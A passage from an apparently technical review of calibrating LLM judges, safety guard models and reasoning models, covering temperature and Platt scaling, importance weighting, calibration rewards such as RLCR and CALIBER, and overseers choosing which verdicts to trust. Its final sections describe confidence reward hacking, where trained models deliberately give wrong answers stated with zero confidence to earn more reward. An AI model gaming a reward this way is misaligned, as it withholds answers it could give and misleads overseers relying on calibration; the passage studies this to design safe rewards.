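The advantage of fitting a temperature to the sixteen new labels, rather than reusing one from another task, is small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% interval for the change in Brier score is −0.254 to −0.097 with the new labels and −0.231 to −0.081 with the reused temperature. Better evidence for the advantage is that the temperature fitted on the new task came first or tied for first in ten different random splits of the questions, and again on the second model's answers.

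Afrin and Shihab rightly give the Brier score more weight than ECE. They computed ECE from four bins of six answers each. With bins this small, luck alone would give even a perfectly calibrated judge an expected ECE of about 0.16 if it gave 0.5 to answers with an even chance of being right.

### Why one parameter transferred better than two

The Platt fit uses its extra parameter $b$ to match the share of right answers on the old task. Suppose 10% of the answers there are right and the judge's scores barely separate them from the wrong ones. The best Platt fit then has a slope near zero and gives every answer a score of about 0.10, which is calibrated on the old task. If 60% of the answers on the new task are right, the Brier score is

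$$(0.10-0.60)^2 + 0.60 \times 0.40 = 0.49.$$

Temperature scaling has no parameter that can encode the old task's base rate, so it can't carry that rate over to a new task. When the judge's scores carry no information, the best fit is a very large $T$, which moves every score close to 0.5 and gives a Brier score of about 0.25 on any task.

In 20.3% of the Platt fits, the slope fell below 0.01, so the corrected score hardly depended on the judge. Afrin and Shihab attribute these collapses to having few labels on tasks where nearly all or nearly none of the answers were right. Isotonic regression has the same weakness, because the heights of its steps are shares of right answers on the old task. With labels from the new task, $b$ helps, but with only sixteen labels the single temperature still did better than Platt scaling.

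Temperature scaling also worked well because these judges were badly overconfident on most tasks, and a temperature above 1 fitted on any one of those tasks helps on the others. Better judges stand to gain less from this. The four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters had an average raw Brier score of 0.299. Platt scaling fitted on another task raised it by 0.018 and did harm in 55% of transfers, while Platt scaling fitted on sixteen new labels lowered it by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a raw score of 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on another task raised it to about 0.284, while fitting on sixteen new labels lowered it to about 0.180 and did no harm in any transfer.

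Sonnet's raw score was already better than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would get, so a temperature large enough to flatten its predictions would have made it worse. The low harm rate of temperature scaling in the table may therefore be due more to the small judges than to the method. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the data cover only one commercial judge and 56 transfers.

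### What unlabelled answers can't settle

Labels for a new task cost money, but its questions, the model's answers and the judge's scores are all available without them. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration from this material alone, however much of it there is:

1. Take a new task on which every answer looks the same to the method and has the same raw score.
2. Imagine two worlds. In world A, a quarter of these answers are right. In world B, three quarters are.
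3. The labelled data from the old task are the same in both worlds, and so are the unlabelled data from the new one. The method therefore gives the same corrected score $q$ in both.
4. Its calibration error is $|q - 1/4|$ in world A and $|q - 3/4|$ in world B. The two errors add up to at least 1/2, so one of them is at least 1/4.

The best choice is $q = 1/2$, which is wrong by exactly 1/4 in both worlds. Choosing $q$ at random doesn't help, because the average errors satisfy the same inequality.

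The same difficulty arises in less extreme cases. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlabelled data determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on a new distribution only if assumptions about the shift fix the probability of each label for every input. The paper also shows that covariate shift and label shift can produce the same unlabelled data but imply different error rates.

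Suppose half the answers on the old task are right, and 80% of the right answers but only 20% of the wrong ones show their working. A judge that gives 0.8 to answers with working and 0.2 to the rest is calibrated. On the new task, the engineer sees that 60% of the answers show their working, which is consistent with either covariate shift or label shift. Under covariate shift, an answer with working is still right 80% of the time, the judge is still calibrated, and overall accuracy is 56%. Under label shift, right and wrong answers show their working as often as before, so two thirds of the answers must be right, and those with working are right 89% of the time.

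Methods that work without new labels thus depend on an assumption about the shift, even if the engineer doesn't state it, but they can still be useful. Garg and colleagues propose one that estimates accuracy as the share of new inputs on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold chosen on the old data. Its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods on their image and text benchmarks, though the researchers also prove that it must fail on some shifts.

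### Importance weighting

If the engineer is willing to assume covariate shift, there is an exact remedy in principle. Importance weighting gives more weight to the labelled examples that are common on the new task and less to those that are rare there. The method goes back to Shimodaira (2000), according to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026). The weight of an input $x$ is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

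For any loss $\ell$, such as the squared error, the expected loss on the new task is

$$\sum_x p_{\text{new}}(x)\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y) = \sum_x p_{\text{old}}(x)\,w(x)\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y).$$

The right side is a weighted average over the old task, where the engineer has labels. Minimizing it gives the best correction for the new task.

In the earlier example of covariate shift, the share of hard questions rose from 50% to 90% and accuracy fell to 72%. The weights are $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ for easy questions, of which the model gets 90% right, and $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ for hard ones, of which it gets 70% right. The weighted accuracy on the old task is

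$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 1.8 \times 0.70 = 0.72,$$

which is exactly right, and it required no label from the new task.

The identity requires covariate shift, and it requires every kind of input that is common on the new task to occur reasonably often on the old one. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) states both conditions. In practice, the engineer must also estimate the weights. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020), which applies the method to isotonic regression, warns that the weighted loss can vary greatly from sample to sample when the inputs have many dimensions, because a few examples then receive most of the weight.

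In the judge study, importance weighting changed nothing. Platt scaling had an average Brier score of 0.362 on the new tasks both with and without weights. Afrin and Shihab estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell the two tasks apart by the words in their questions. It usually did so perfectly, with a median AUROC of 1.0. When two tasks have nothing in common, no old question resembles the new ones, so there is nothing to give more weight to. After the usual steps of capping the largest weights and rescaling the rest, the 24 questions all counted almost equally. A standard measure of how many examples a weighted sample is worth,

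$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

had a median of 23.9, and equal weights would have given 24.

A faulty implementation could have produced the same result, so they also built an artificial shift that weighting should correct. Answers with scores below the median were right 75% of the time, and those above it 25% of the time. Their Platt curve could not fit this pattern because it could not slope downwards. The old task had mostly high scores and the new one mostly low scores. On the new task, plain Platt scaling had a Brier score of 0.324. Weighting lowered it to 0.256 with estimated weights and 0.257 with the true weights, so the method works when its conditions hold. A richer description of the questions might have revealed some overlap between the real tasks, but this experiment did not test one.

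Assuming label shift gave worse results. Under this assumption, Afrin and Shihab tried a correction that estimates the new share of right answers from the unlabelled scores. It lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214 in an artificial label shift. On the real tasks, the score was 0.023 higher than with no correction, and the correction did harm in 49% of transfers. The difference between a mathematics problem and a conversation summary apparently fits neither assumption.

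### A certificate that rejects bad corrections

The accuracy gap, the difference between the shares of right answers on the old and new tasks, was a weak guide to when an engineer should discard the correction. Its correlation with the change in Brier score from Platt scaling was 0.25 on the first model's answers, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and 0.09 on the second model's. The Brier score of the raw scores on the sixteen new labels was a steadier guide to the size of the error after correction.

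The gap does give a guarantee of a limited kind. Let $\pi$ be the share of right answers on a task and $\mu$ the average corrected score. The calibration error on the new task is at least $|\pi_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{new}}|$, because the average size of the errors can't be smaller than the size of their average. Adding and subtracting the values for the old task gives

$$\text{error} \ge |\pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}}| - |\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{old}}| - |\pi_{\text{old}} - \mu_{\text{old}}|.$$

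In words, if accuracy has changed by more than the average score has, the correction must be wrong on the new task.

The certificate estimates these quantities from labelled samples and subtracts a margin for sampling error, $4\epsilon_{\text{old}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{new}}$, where

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\bigl(4(K+1)/\delta\bigr)}{2n}}$$

for $K$ candidate corrections, $n$ labels and a permitted failure rate $\delta$. If the result exceeds a tolerance, the engineer rejects the correction. A result below it is no endorsement.

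With six corrections, a failure rate of 5% and sixteen labels from each task, $\epsilon$ is about 0.44 and the whole margin is about 2.7. An accuracy gap can't exceed 1, so the certificate can't reject anything with so few labels, and it rejected none of the 2,688 cases in the real data. With 1,024 labels from each task, the margin is still 0.33. The certificate subtracts this margin from the estimated bound, so the estimate must reach 0.43 to show that the error exceeds a tolerance of 0.10. In simulations with that many labels, the certificate rejected 13% of the corrections that were bad enough to reject.

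Part of this weakness comes from the certificate's design, which goes through the old task even though it also needs labels from the new one. With those labels, an engineer can estimate $|\pi_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{new}}|$ directly, with a margin of only $2\epsilon_{\text{new}}$, or about 0.11 at 1,024 labels. The resulting bound is never lower than the one that goes through the old task. Neither bound would detect a shift in which high and low scores swap meanings while the averages stay the same. With a few dozen labels, the sensible course is to fit a new temperature.

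### Better probabilities and worse decisions

A lower Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions. Afrin and Shihab simulated an overseer who accepts an answer if its score is at least 0.5 and otherwise abstains, which incurs a loss of 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on the seven other tasks raised the average loss from 0.507 to 0.728 and reduced the share of answers the overseer accepted from 74% to 37%.

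For example, a judge might give 0.9 to answers that are right 60% of the time, and a correction fitted on harder tasks might lower that to 0.4. The calibration error falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and the Brier score improves from 0.33 to 0.28, but the overseer now rejects answers that are more likely right than wrong.

Temperature scaling can cause this problem at any cut-off except 0.5, because it never moves a score across 0.5. The right cut-off also depends on the loss from accepting a wrong answer, which Afrin and Shihab do not report. If that loss is 1, an overseer with calibrated scores should accept answers that score above 0.5, and if it is 2, above 0.75. So the experiment shows that a correction can disrupt an existing rule, but not how much an overseer would lose if they chose the cut-off to suit the losses involved.

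### Small judges and larger ones

The study has considerable limits. The 448 transfers in each main set involve only 64 combinations of judge and task, and each result depends on 24 test questions. The two models that wrote the answers were very small. The prompt asked judges to rate how correct an answer was, from 0 (completely wrong) to 1 (fully correct), so a score of 0.5 could mean that the answer was half right instead of that it had an even chance of being right. On the summarization task, a small language model decided 65% of the labels.

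Newer and larger judges also give scores that are too high or too low overall. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge set-ups with workers who had rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. Ratings ran from 1 to 9, with 7 or more meaning that the answer was usable without edits. All the judges ordered the answers better than chance, yet their estimates of the share of usable answers ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, while the workers' ratings put it at 61.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored answers 3.2 points lower than the workers did on average.

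Fitting a correction to the workers' ratings largely removed this average bias on tasks left out of the fit. But the corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Some of the unexplained variation is disagreement among people, since only one worker rated each answer. Like temperature scaling on the small judges, the correction fixed the overall level of the scores but added little information about individual answers.

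The difficulty of the old task matters too. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a method that sets a cut-off for a judge's confidence so that at most 10% of the accepted verdicts are wrong. When the cut-off was set on an easy benchmark and used on harder ones, up to 20% of the accepted verdicts were wrong. Cut-offs moved from harder to easier benchmarks kept the error rate between 3.5% and 6.7%, within the limit, but the overseer rejected verdicts unnecessarily. An engineer who must reuse a cut-off from another task should probably choose a harder one. All these results hold for answers written without regard to the judge, and a model that has changed in response to the judge poses a separate problem.

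### Safety classifiers

Guard models are language models that classify prompts or responses as safe or harmful, and developers use them to block dangerous requests. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models and found most of them overconfident. WildGuard, one of the nine, classified jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around a model's safeguards) very accurately but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.349 on them.

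Liu and colleagues then fitted a temperature for each guard on one small set of prompts, XSTest, and applied it to every dataset. On prompts, the reported average ECE improved slightly for four of six guards, but those averages include XSTest, the data used for fitting. Without XSTest, average ECE fell by 0.004 to 0.007 for three guards and rose by 0.004 to 0.010 for the other three, which is practically no effect. On responses, ECE fell by 0.005 to 0.033 for eight of nine guards. It rose from 0.114 to 0.145 for MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated before the temperature was applied.

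The same correction looks far better when the test data resemble the fitting data. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) pooled seven safety benchmarks, fitted a temperature for each of six general-purpose models on half of the items, and tested it on the other half. The correction cut ECE to between a sixth and a third of its original value. It didn't change the models' decisions, so Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 85% of the harmless items. Four dedicated guard models had a lower average ECE than the general-purpose models without any correction, but they missed between 11% and 50% of the harmful items.

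Training may calibrate a judge for a new task better than reusing a temperature fitted on another task. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares guard models and reports the lowest average expected calibration error, 0.0875, for LLaDA-Guard, which is built on a model that learns to reconstruct masked text. Some of the most accurate guards, including Qwen3Guard, had less reliable confidence scores.

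Many commercial guards give a verdict but no confidence score. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained separate models on twelve datasets to predict whether a guard's verdict was right, then tested them on a thirteenth. The best model had an ECE of 0.206 on the unfamiliar data, so its probabilities were off by about 20 percentage points on average. Its AUROC was 0.78, good enough to help decide which verdicts to check. With the best ranking for each of three guards, an operator could accept 38% to 52% of the verdicts if 15% of the accepted verdicts could be wrong, but would need labels from the new data to find the cut-off for that error rate.

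## Repairing a language model's confidence afterwards or training it in

An overseer can also ask the answering model how sure it is. Language models are usually overconfident after their final training. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare training models to give accurate confidence with correcting their confidence afterwards, but most leave out the simplest correction, a fitted temperature.

### How training on correctness inflates confidence

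In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For most reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a lucky guess therefore gets the same score as a well-founded answer.

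It also pushes probabilities to extremes. Suppose a model can't tell a group of yes-or-no questions apart, and "yes" is right for 60% of them. Let $s$ be the probability it gives to "yes". Under log loss, the best $s$ is 0.6. Under the correctness reward, the expected score is

$$0.6s + 0.4(1-s) = 0.4 + 0.2s,$$

which is highest at $s = 1$. Over many updates, a small advantage turns into near-certainty. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) give essentially this explanation in *Know When You're Wrong*.

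Written reasoning makes the problem worse. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models. The token that states the final answer had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to almost 100% of the responses, whether the answer was right or wrong. When they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning for a different answer, taken from another question, the final answer changed in 92% to 100% of cases, and its probability was still close to 1. The last token apparently copies the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability carries almost no information about whether the reasoning is sound. Training on correctness can't easily fix this, because it can only reinforce responses that the model already produces, and almost none of them have a moderate probability at that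 token.

Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, can harm calibration more than reinforcement learning on correctness does. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.149 after supervised training alone. Preference training raised it to 0.251, and reinforcement learning on correctness then left it at 0.252.

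### Repairs after training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known example of post-training damaging calibration. On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, GPT-4's ECE was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after post-training. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, reports similar overconfidence in a model trained on human feedback, and a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it across all their evaluations. That temperature lowers a confidence of 0.95 on a two-option question to 0.76. If every model's overconfidence were this uniform, developers would have little reason to train for calibration.

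Fitting a temperature normally requires labelled answers. Luo and colleagues' method, DACA, instead uses the base model, the version before post-training, as a reference. The engineer runs the base and post-trained models on unlabelled questions, discards the questions they answer differently, and picks the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

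Questions on which the base model and the finished model disagree need to be discarded because enough of them would push the fitted temperature far too high and make the finished model underconfident. For example, on a question with two options, the base model might give option A a probability of 0.4 while the finished model chooses A. No temperature can lower the probability of the finished model's choice below 0.5, so the closest match to 0.4 is 0.5, which requires an infinite temperature. The base model's 0.4 is also the wrong target, because post-training usually makes a model more accurate.

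On MMLU, DACA lowered the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 0.237 to 0.086, while a temperature fitted on labelled examples lowered it to 0.097. DACA also did slightly better than the labelled temperature on two of the three other models in the main comparison. The labelled temperature probably did worse because a separate one was fitted for each subject, on few labelled questions. The base model can come from a different family than the model being calibrated. With Gemma-3-12B's base model as the reference, DACA lowered the ECE of GPT-4o on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

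The proof that unlabelled data can't guarantee calibration applies to DACA too. Instead of using labels, DACA assumes that the base model is calibrated on the new task, which nobody can check without labels. The remaining error depended somewhat on how well calibrated the base model was. Across the three base models tried on GPT-4o, ECE was lower when the base model was better calibrated. DACA also applies its temperature to questions on which the two models disagree, though it leaves those questions out when fitting the temperature.

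Another way to repair a model's confidence is to change its weights. Xie, Liu and Yao took Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and gave it further supervised training on seven tasks. For classification, confidence was the probability of the chosen label. For open questions, it was the probability that the model would say "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. For mathematics and trivia, they trained the model on its own correct solutions, because training on the benchmark's solutions lowered its accuracy on school mathematics from 92.5% to 83.1%.

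| Further training of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement on correctness | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Preference pairs | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Reinforcement learning lowered the ECE slightly because accuracy rose while confidence remained extreme. Only supervised training improved both calibration and discrimination, and rescaling a yes-or-no confidence with a temperature could not have produced the gain in AUROC. But Xie and colleagues tested the model on the same seven tasks they had trained it on and did not compare the result with a fitted temperature.

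In one of their applications, a system answers trivia questions and looks up sources only when its confidence is below a threshold. Before the repair, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%, because most confidences were close to 0 or 1. Afterwards, it increased the share from 2% to 84%, so the operator could control how often the system looked up sources. At a similar number of lookups, though, accuracy rose about as much before the repair (7.9 percentage points from looking up 21.5% of the questions) as after it (8.3 points from 19.4%). This suggests that most of the practical benefit came from spreading the confidences out, which a temperature also does.

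### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues train confidence and answers together. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model reason, answer, write an analysis of its uncertainty and then state a confidence $q$. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

The first term is the usual correctness reward, and the second is the Brier penalty, a proper scoring rule. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

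$$p - \bigl[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The best report is $q = p$, since any other $q$ lowers the expected score by $(q-p)^2$. With $q = p$, the expected score is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. For example, if a model reports honestly, its expected score is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance.

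The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs so that some questions were much harder than others. For comparison, they trained the same model on correctness alone and fitted several confidence estimators to its answers. Two were classifiers built from a second 7-billion-parameter model, one fitted with log loss and one with the Brier score. Another was a linear probe on the final layer. They also tested the average probability of the answer's tokens, which required no fitting. The unseen tasks were six other sets of questions on trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

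| Method | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, unseen tasks | AUROC, unseen tasks | Brier, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness training, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness training, answer probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Fitted classifier (log loss) | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Fitted classifier (Brier) | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
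| Fitted linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR did this with almost no loss of accuracy. It scored 62.1% on HotpotQA, against 63.0% for correctness training, and 56.2% against 53.9% on the unseen tasks. Its lead over the better classifier was small on the training task. On the unseen tasks, its ECE was also only slightly lower, but it separated right answers from wrong ones much better. The linear probe did worst of the fitted estimators, though probes on other models have done much better.

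An average ECE of 0.21 is still a large error. An overseer who sees a confidence of 0.80 on an unfamiliar task can't assume that about 80% of such answers are correct. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1 on unseen tasks.

Part of RLCR's advantage on unseen tasks seems to come from the written analysis. When the researchers told the trained model to skip it, the ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the unseen tasks, slightly above the better classifier's 0.24. The correctness-trained model still had an ECE of 0.39 on unseen tasks when it wrote an analysis, so asking for one was not enough. The researchers suggest that RLCR might also generalize because the model has to keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improves during training, and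 because it can use the same internal representations for answering and for judging the answer. The experiments did not isolate either effect.

The results for mathematics were less favourable to RLCR. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR and both classifiers had an ECE of 0.10, but RLCR had an AUROC of only 0.67, against 0.78 for the classifiers, so an overseer choosing which solutions to check would have done better with a classifier. On unseen tasks, RLCR had an ECE of 0.25, against 0.27 and 0.33 for the classifiers. Adding a short round of supervised training on examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR raised its AUROC on mathematics to 0.78 and lowered its ECE on unseen tasks to 0.18, but also reduced accuracy on those tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%.

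### The missing temperature

None of these baselines is temperature scaling, though the published averages suggest it would have been competitive. On HotpotQA, the correctness-trained model's answer probabilities had the highest AUROC of any method, 0.72, but they were badly scaled, with an ECE of 0.36. Temperature scaling would have preserved the AUROC and probably removed much of the ECE, without a second large model or a new training run. RLCR would still have ranked answers better on unseen tasks.

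The correctness-trained model's stated confidences are a harder case. Their ECE equals the model's error rate, so the model must have stated nearly 100% on almost every answer. A correction fitted on HotpotQA could do little except replace that with the accuracy there, 0.63. For a constant confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$, the Brier score is

$$c^2 - 2ca + a,$$

which is linear in $a$, so the average accuracy over several tasks is enough to compute the average score. With $c = 0.63$ and $a = 0.539$, it is 0.257. A constant that says nothing about individual answers would thus have beaten every fitted estimator in the table on unseen tasks, where the best scored 0.27. RLCR, at 0.21, would have beaten the constant. For the models trained on mathematics, the same calculation gives 0.29 for the constant, and RLCR scored 0.28. Outside mathematics, then, the probabilities it had learned were barely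 more useful than a single number.

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) compare a trained report with a fitted probe more cleanly. They let the model answer first, then hold the answer fixed and reward only the confidence, using a logarithmic score, so accuracy stays about the same. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this training lowered the ECE of Llama-3-8B from 0.346 to 0.023, while a probe reached 0.019. The probe had the lower ECE on the training task for all five models they tested, and the gap was sometimes wide. On Qwen-2.5-3B, the probe's ECE was 0.019 and the trained report's was 0.148. The trained report had the higher AUROC on four of the five models.

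On new tasks, the trained report was better calibrated than the probe. On medical exam questions, its ECE was 0.115, against 0.210 for the probe and 0.448 for the untrained model. On common-sense questions, its ECE was 0.293, against 0.482 for the probe and 0.282 for the untrained model. Training therefore did not improve calibration on the common-sense questions, although it raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.64.

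### A comparison that includes temperature scaling

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) included a fitted temperature in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, which tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the training and calibration questions came from the same collection as the test questions. In the other, the only data available to the methods was Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers.

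The paper's own method, CALM, changes the model's weights. During training, it gives each token in the vocabulary a multiplier and an offset, and adjusts them to make the model's predictions on held-out questions as spread out as possible. A constraint keeps the weights close to those that minimize the ordinary training loss, which prevents the model from becoming uncertain about everything. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

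| Model | No correction | Temperature, other data | CALM, other data | Temperature, same data | CALM, same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.175 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

When fitted on labels from the right collection, the temperature did best on every model, by a factor of four or more on two of them. When it was fitted on other data, it improved calibration for two models and worsened it for two, and the average ECE stayed at 0.17. CALM lowered the average to 0.08. Kadavath and colleagues found a single temperature that worked everywhere, but that evidently depended on their model and tests, so a developer can't count on finding one.

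CALM is an unusual form of learned calibration because its objective never compares confidence with accuracy. It lowers confidence, which helps an overconfident model but would presumably harm an underconfident one, as would a temperature above 1. This may be why Mistral-7B was far better calibrated after training on other data than after training on the test's own collection. Mistral-7B's accuracy also fell, from 59.8% to 51.6%, whereas temperature scaling never lowers accuracy. Jin and colleagues report that the results for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 varied considerably between training runs.

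Training for calibration does not guarantee an advantage either. An earlier method in the same comparison, calibration-aware fine-tuning, had an ECE of at least 0.17 on all four models in the condition with other data. On Vicuna-7B and OLMo-2-7B, it did worse than no correction.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR by having the model state one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers. The first can depend only on the question, so its training target is the share of the model's attempts at that question that are right. If 6 of 10 attempts succeed, the target is 0.6 for all ten. The second, which the overseer uses, can also depend on the finished solution, so its target is 1 if that particular answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

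They trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested them on GPQA (difficult science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short questions about obscure facts). The table gives the ECE for each method, including their reimplementation of RLCR.

| Test | Model | Correctness training | RLCR | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7B | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 |
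| Mathematics | 30B | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 7B | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 |
| GPQA | 30B | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 |
| TriviaQA | 30B | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 |
| SimpleQA | 30B | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

The 30B model's calibration error of 0.025 on GPQA is the best evidence here that calibration learned on one subject can carry over to another. Its AUROC there was 0.73, so the low error did not come from stating the same number every time. The mathematics results look somewhat better than they should, because Finlay and colleagues chose which saved version of each model to report by its performance on the same test problems. They did not do this for the other three tests.

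The 7B model's confidence on GPQA looks worse by AUROC and Brier score than by ECE. The AUROC was 0.585, about the same as before calibration training. The Brier score was 0.246, and always stating 38%, the model's accuracy, would have scored a better 0.236. On SimpleQA, training made both models less confident, but still far too confident for such hard questions. They were right only about 5% of the time, and their confidence was off by 30 to 40 percentage points. Always stating 5% would have given a Brier score of about 0.05, against 0.163 for the 7B model and 0.214 for the 30B model.

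To test whether the targets mattered, Finlay and colleagues swapped them, training the first confidence towards the individual result and the second towards the success rate. The swap raised ECE for both models on all three unfamiliar tests, for example from 0.025 to 0.143 for the 30B model on GPQA. On mathematics, it made the 30B model worse and the 7B model slightly better. Matching each confidence to what the model can know at that point therefore seems to help mainly on unfamiliar questions. The study compares only ways of training, with no fitted correction as a baseline, so it doesn't show how a temperature or a classifier would have done.

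### When a wrong answer pays better

Unlike a fitted temperature, a calibration reward can make the model's answers worse. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied rewards under which a model gets more reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating that it is almost certainly wrong. They call this confidence reward hacking.

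Multiply the Brier penalty in RLCR's reward by a weight $k$. An honest model whose answer has a chance $p$ of being right then expects

$$p - k\,p(1-p).$$

With $k = 2$ and $p = 0.3$, an honest attempt earns $0.3 - 2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = -0.12$. If the model instead gives an answer that is sure to be wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, it receives no reward and no penalty, for a total of 0. Giving up is better than an honest attempt whenever $p$ is below $1 - 1/k$, which is one half for $k = 2$. With $k = 1$, the honest attempt earns $p^2$ and is never worse than giving up. If the developer rewards only calibration and omits the correctness term, the honest attempt earns $-p(1-p)$, so a deliberate error is at least as good on every question.

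Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with these and other rewards. One data set was a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random, which left some questions without the information needed to answer them. The table gives accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty, $k = 1$ (RLCR) | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 |
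| Correctness and Brier penalty, $k = 2$ | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 0.202 | 0.062 | 0.020 |
| Brier penalty only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Doubling the penalty made the model lose 16% of its right answers on easy questions and 53% on hard ones, which fits the threshold. The logarithmic penalty, which has a higher threshold of about 0.65, did more damage. Some of the trained models' responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. An overseer may welcome that when the information is missing, but the model also responded this way to questions it could have answered. A calibration test would not reveal the problem, because a model that is always wrong and always states a confidence of 0 has an expected calibration error of zero.

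On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the model trained on correctness alone solved 53% of the easy problems and 42% of the hard ones. Models trained with the doubled Brier penalty or the logarithmic penalty solved almost none at any difficulty. Yet the doubled penalty had practically no effect on BigMath, an easier set, or on HotpotQA with all its paragraphs. A reward that allows hacking does not always lead to it, so normal accuracy on one data set doesn't show that the reward is safe on another.

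### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards rule this incentive out. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer given with confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. The reward is safe, in the weak sense that a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward, if it meets three conditions:

1. Honest reporting is optimal at every $p$, which requires $p f'(p) + (1-p) g'(p) = 0$.
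2. As confidence rises, $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises.
3. As confidence approaches zero, a right answer still earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The third condition is the one that the hackable rewards violate. An honest model expects $E(p) = p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$. The derivative of this is

$$E'(p) = f(p) - g(p) + \bigl[p f'(p) + (1-p) g'(p)\bigr] = f(p) - g(p),$$

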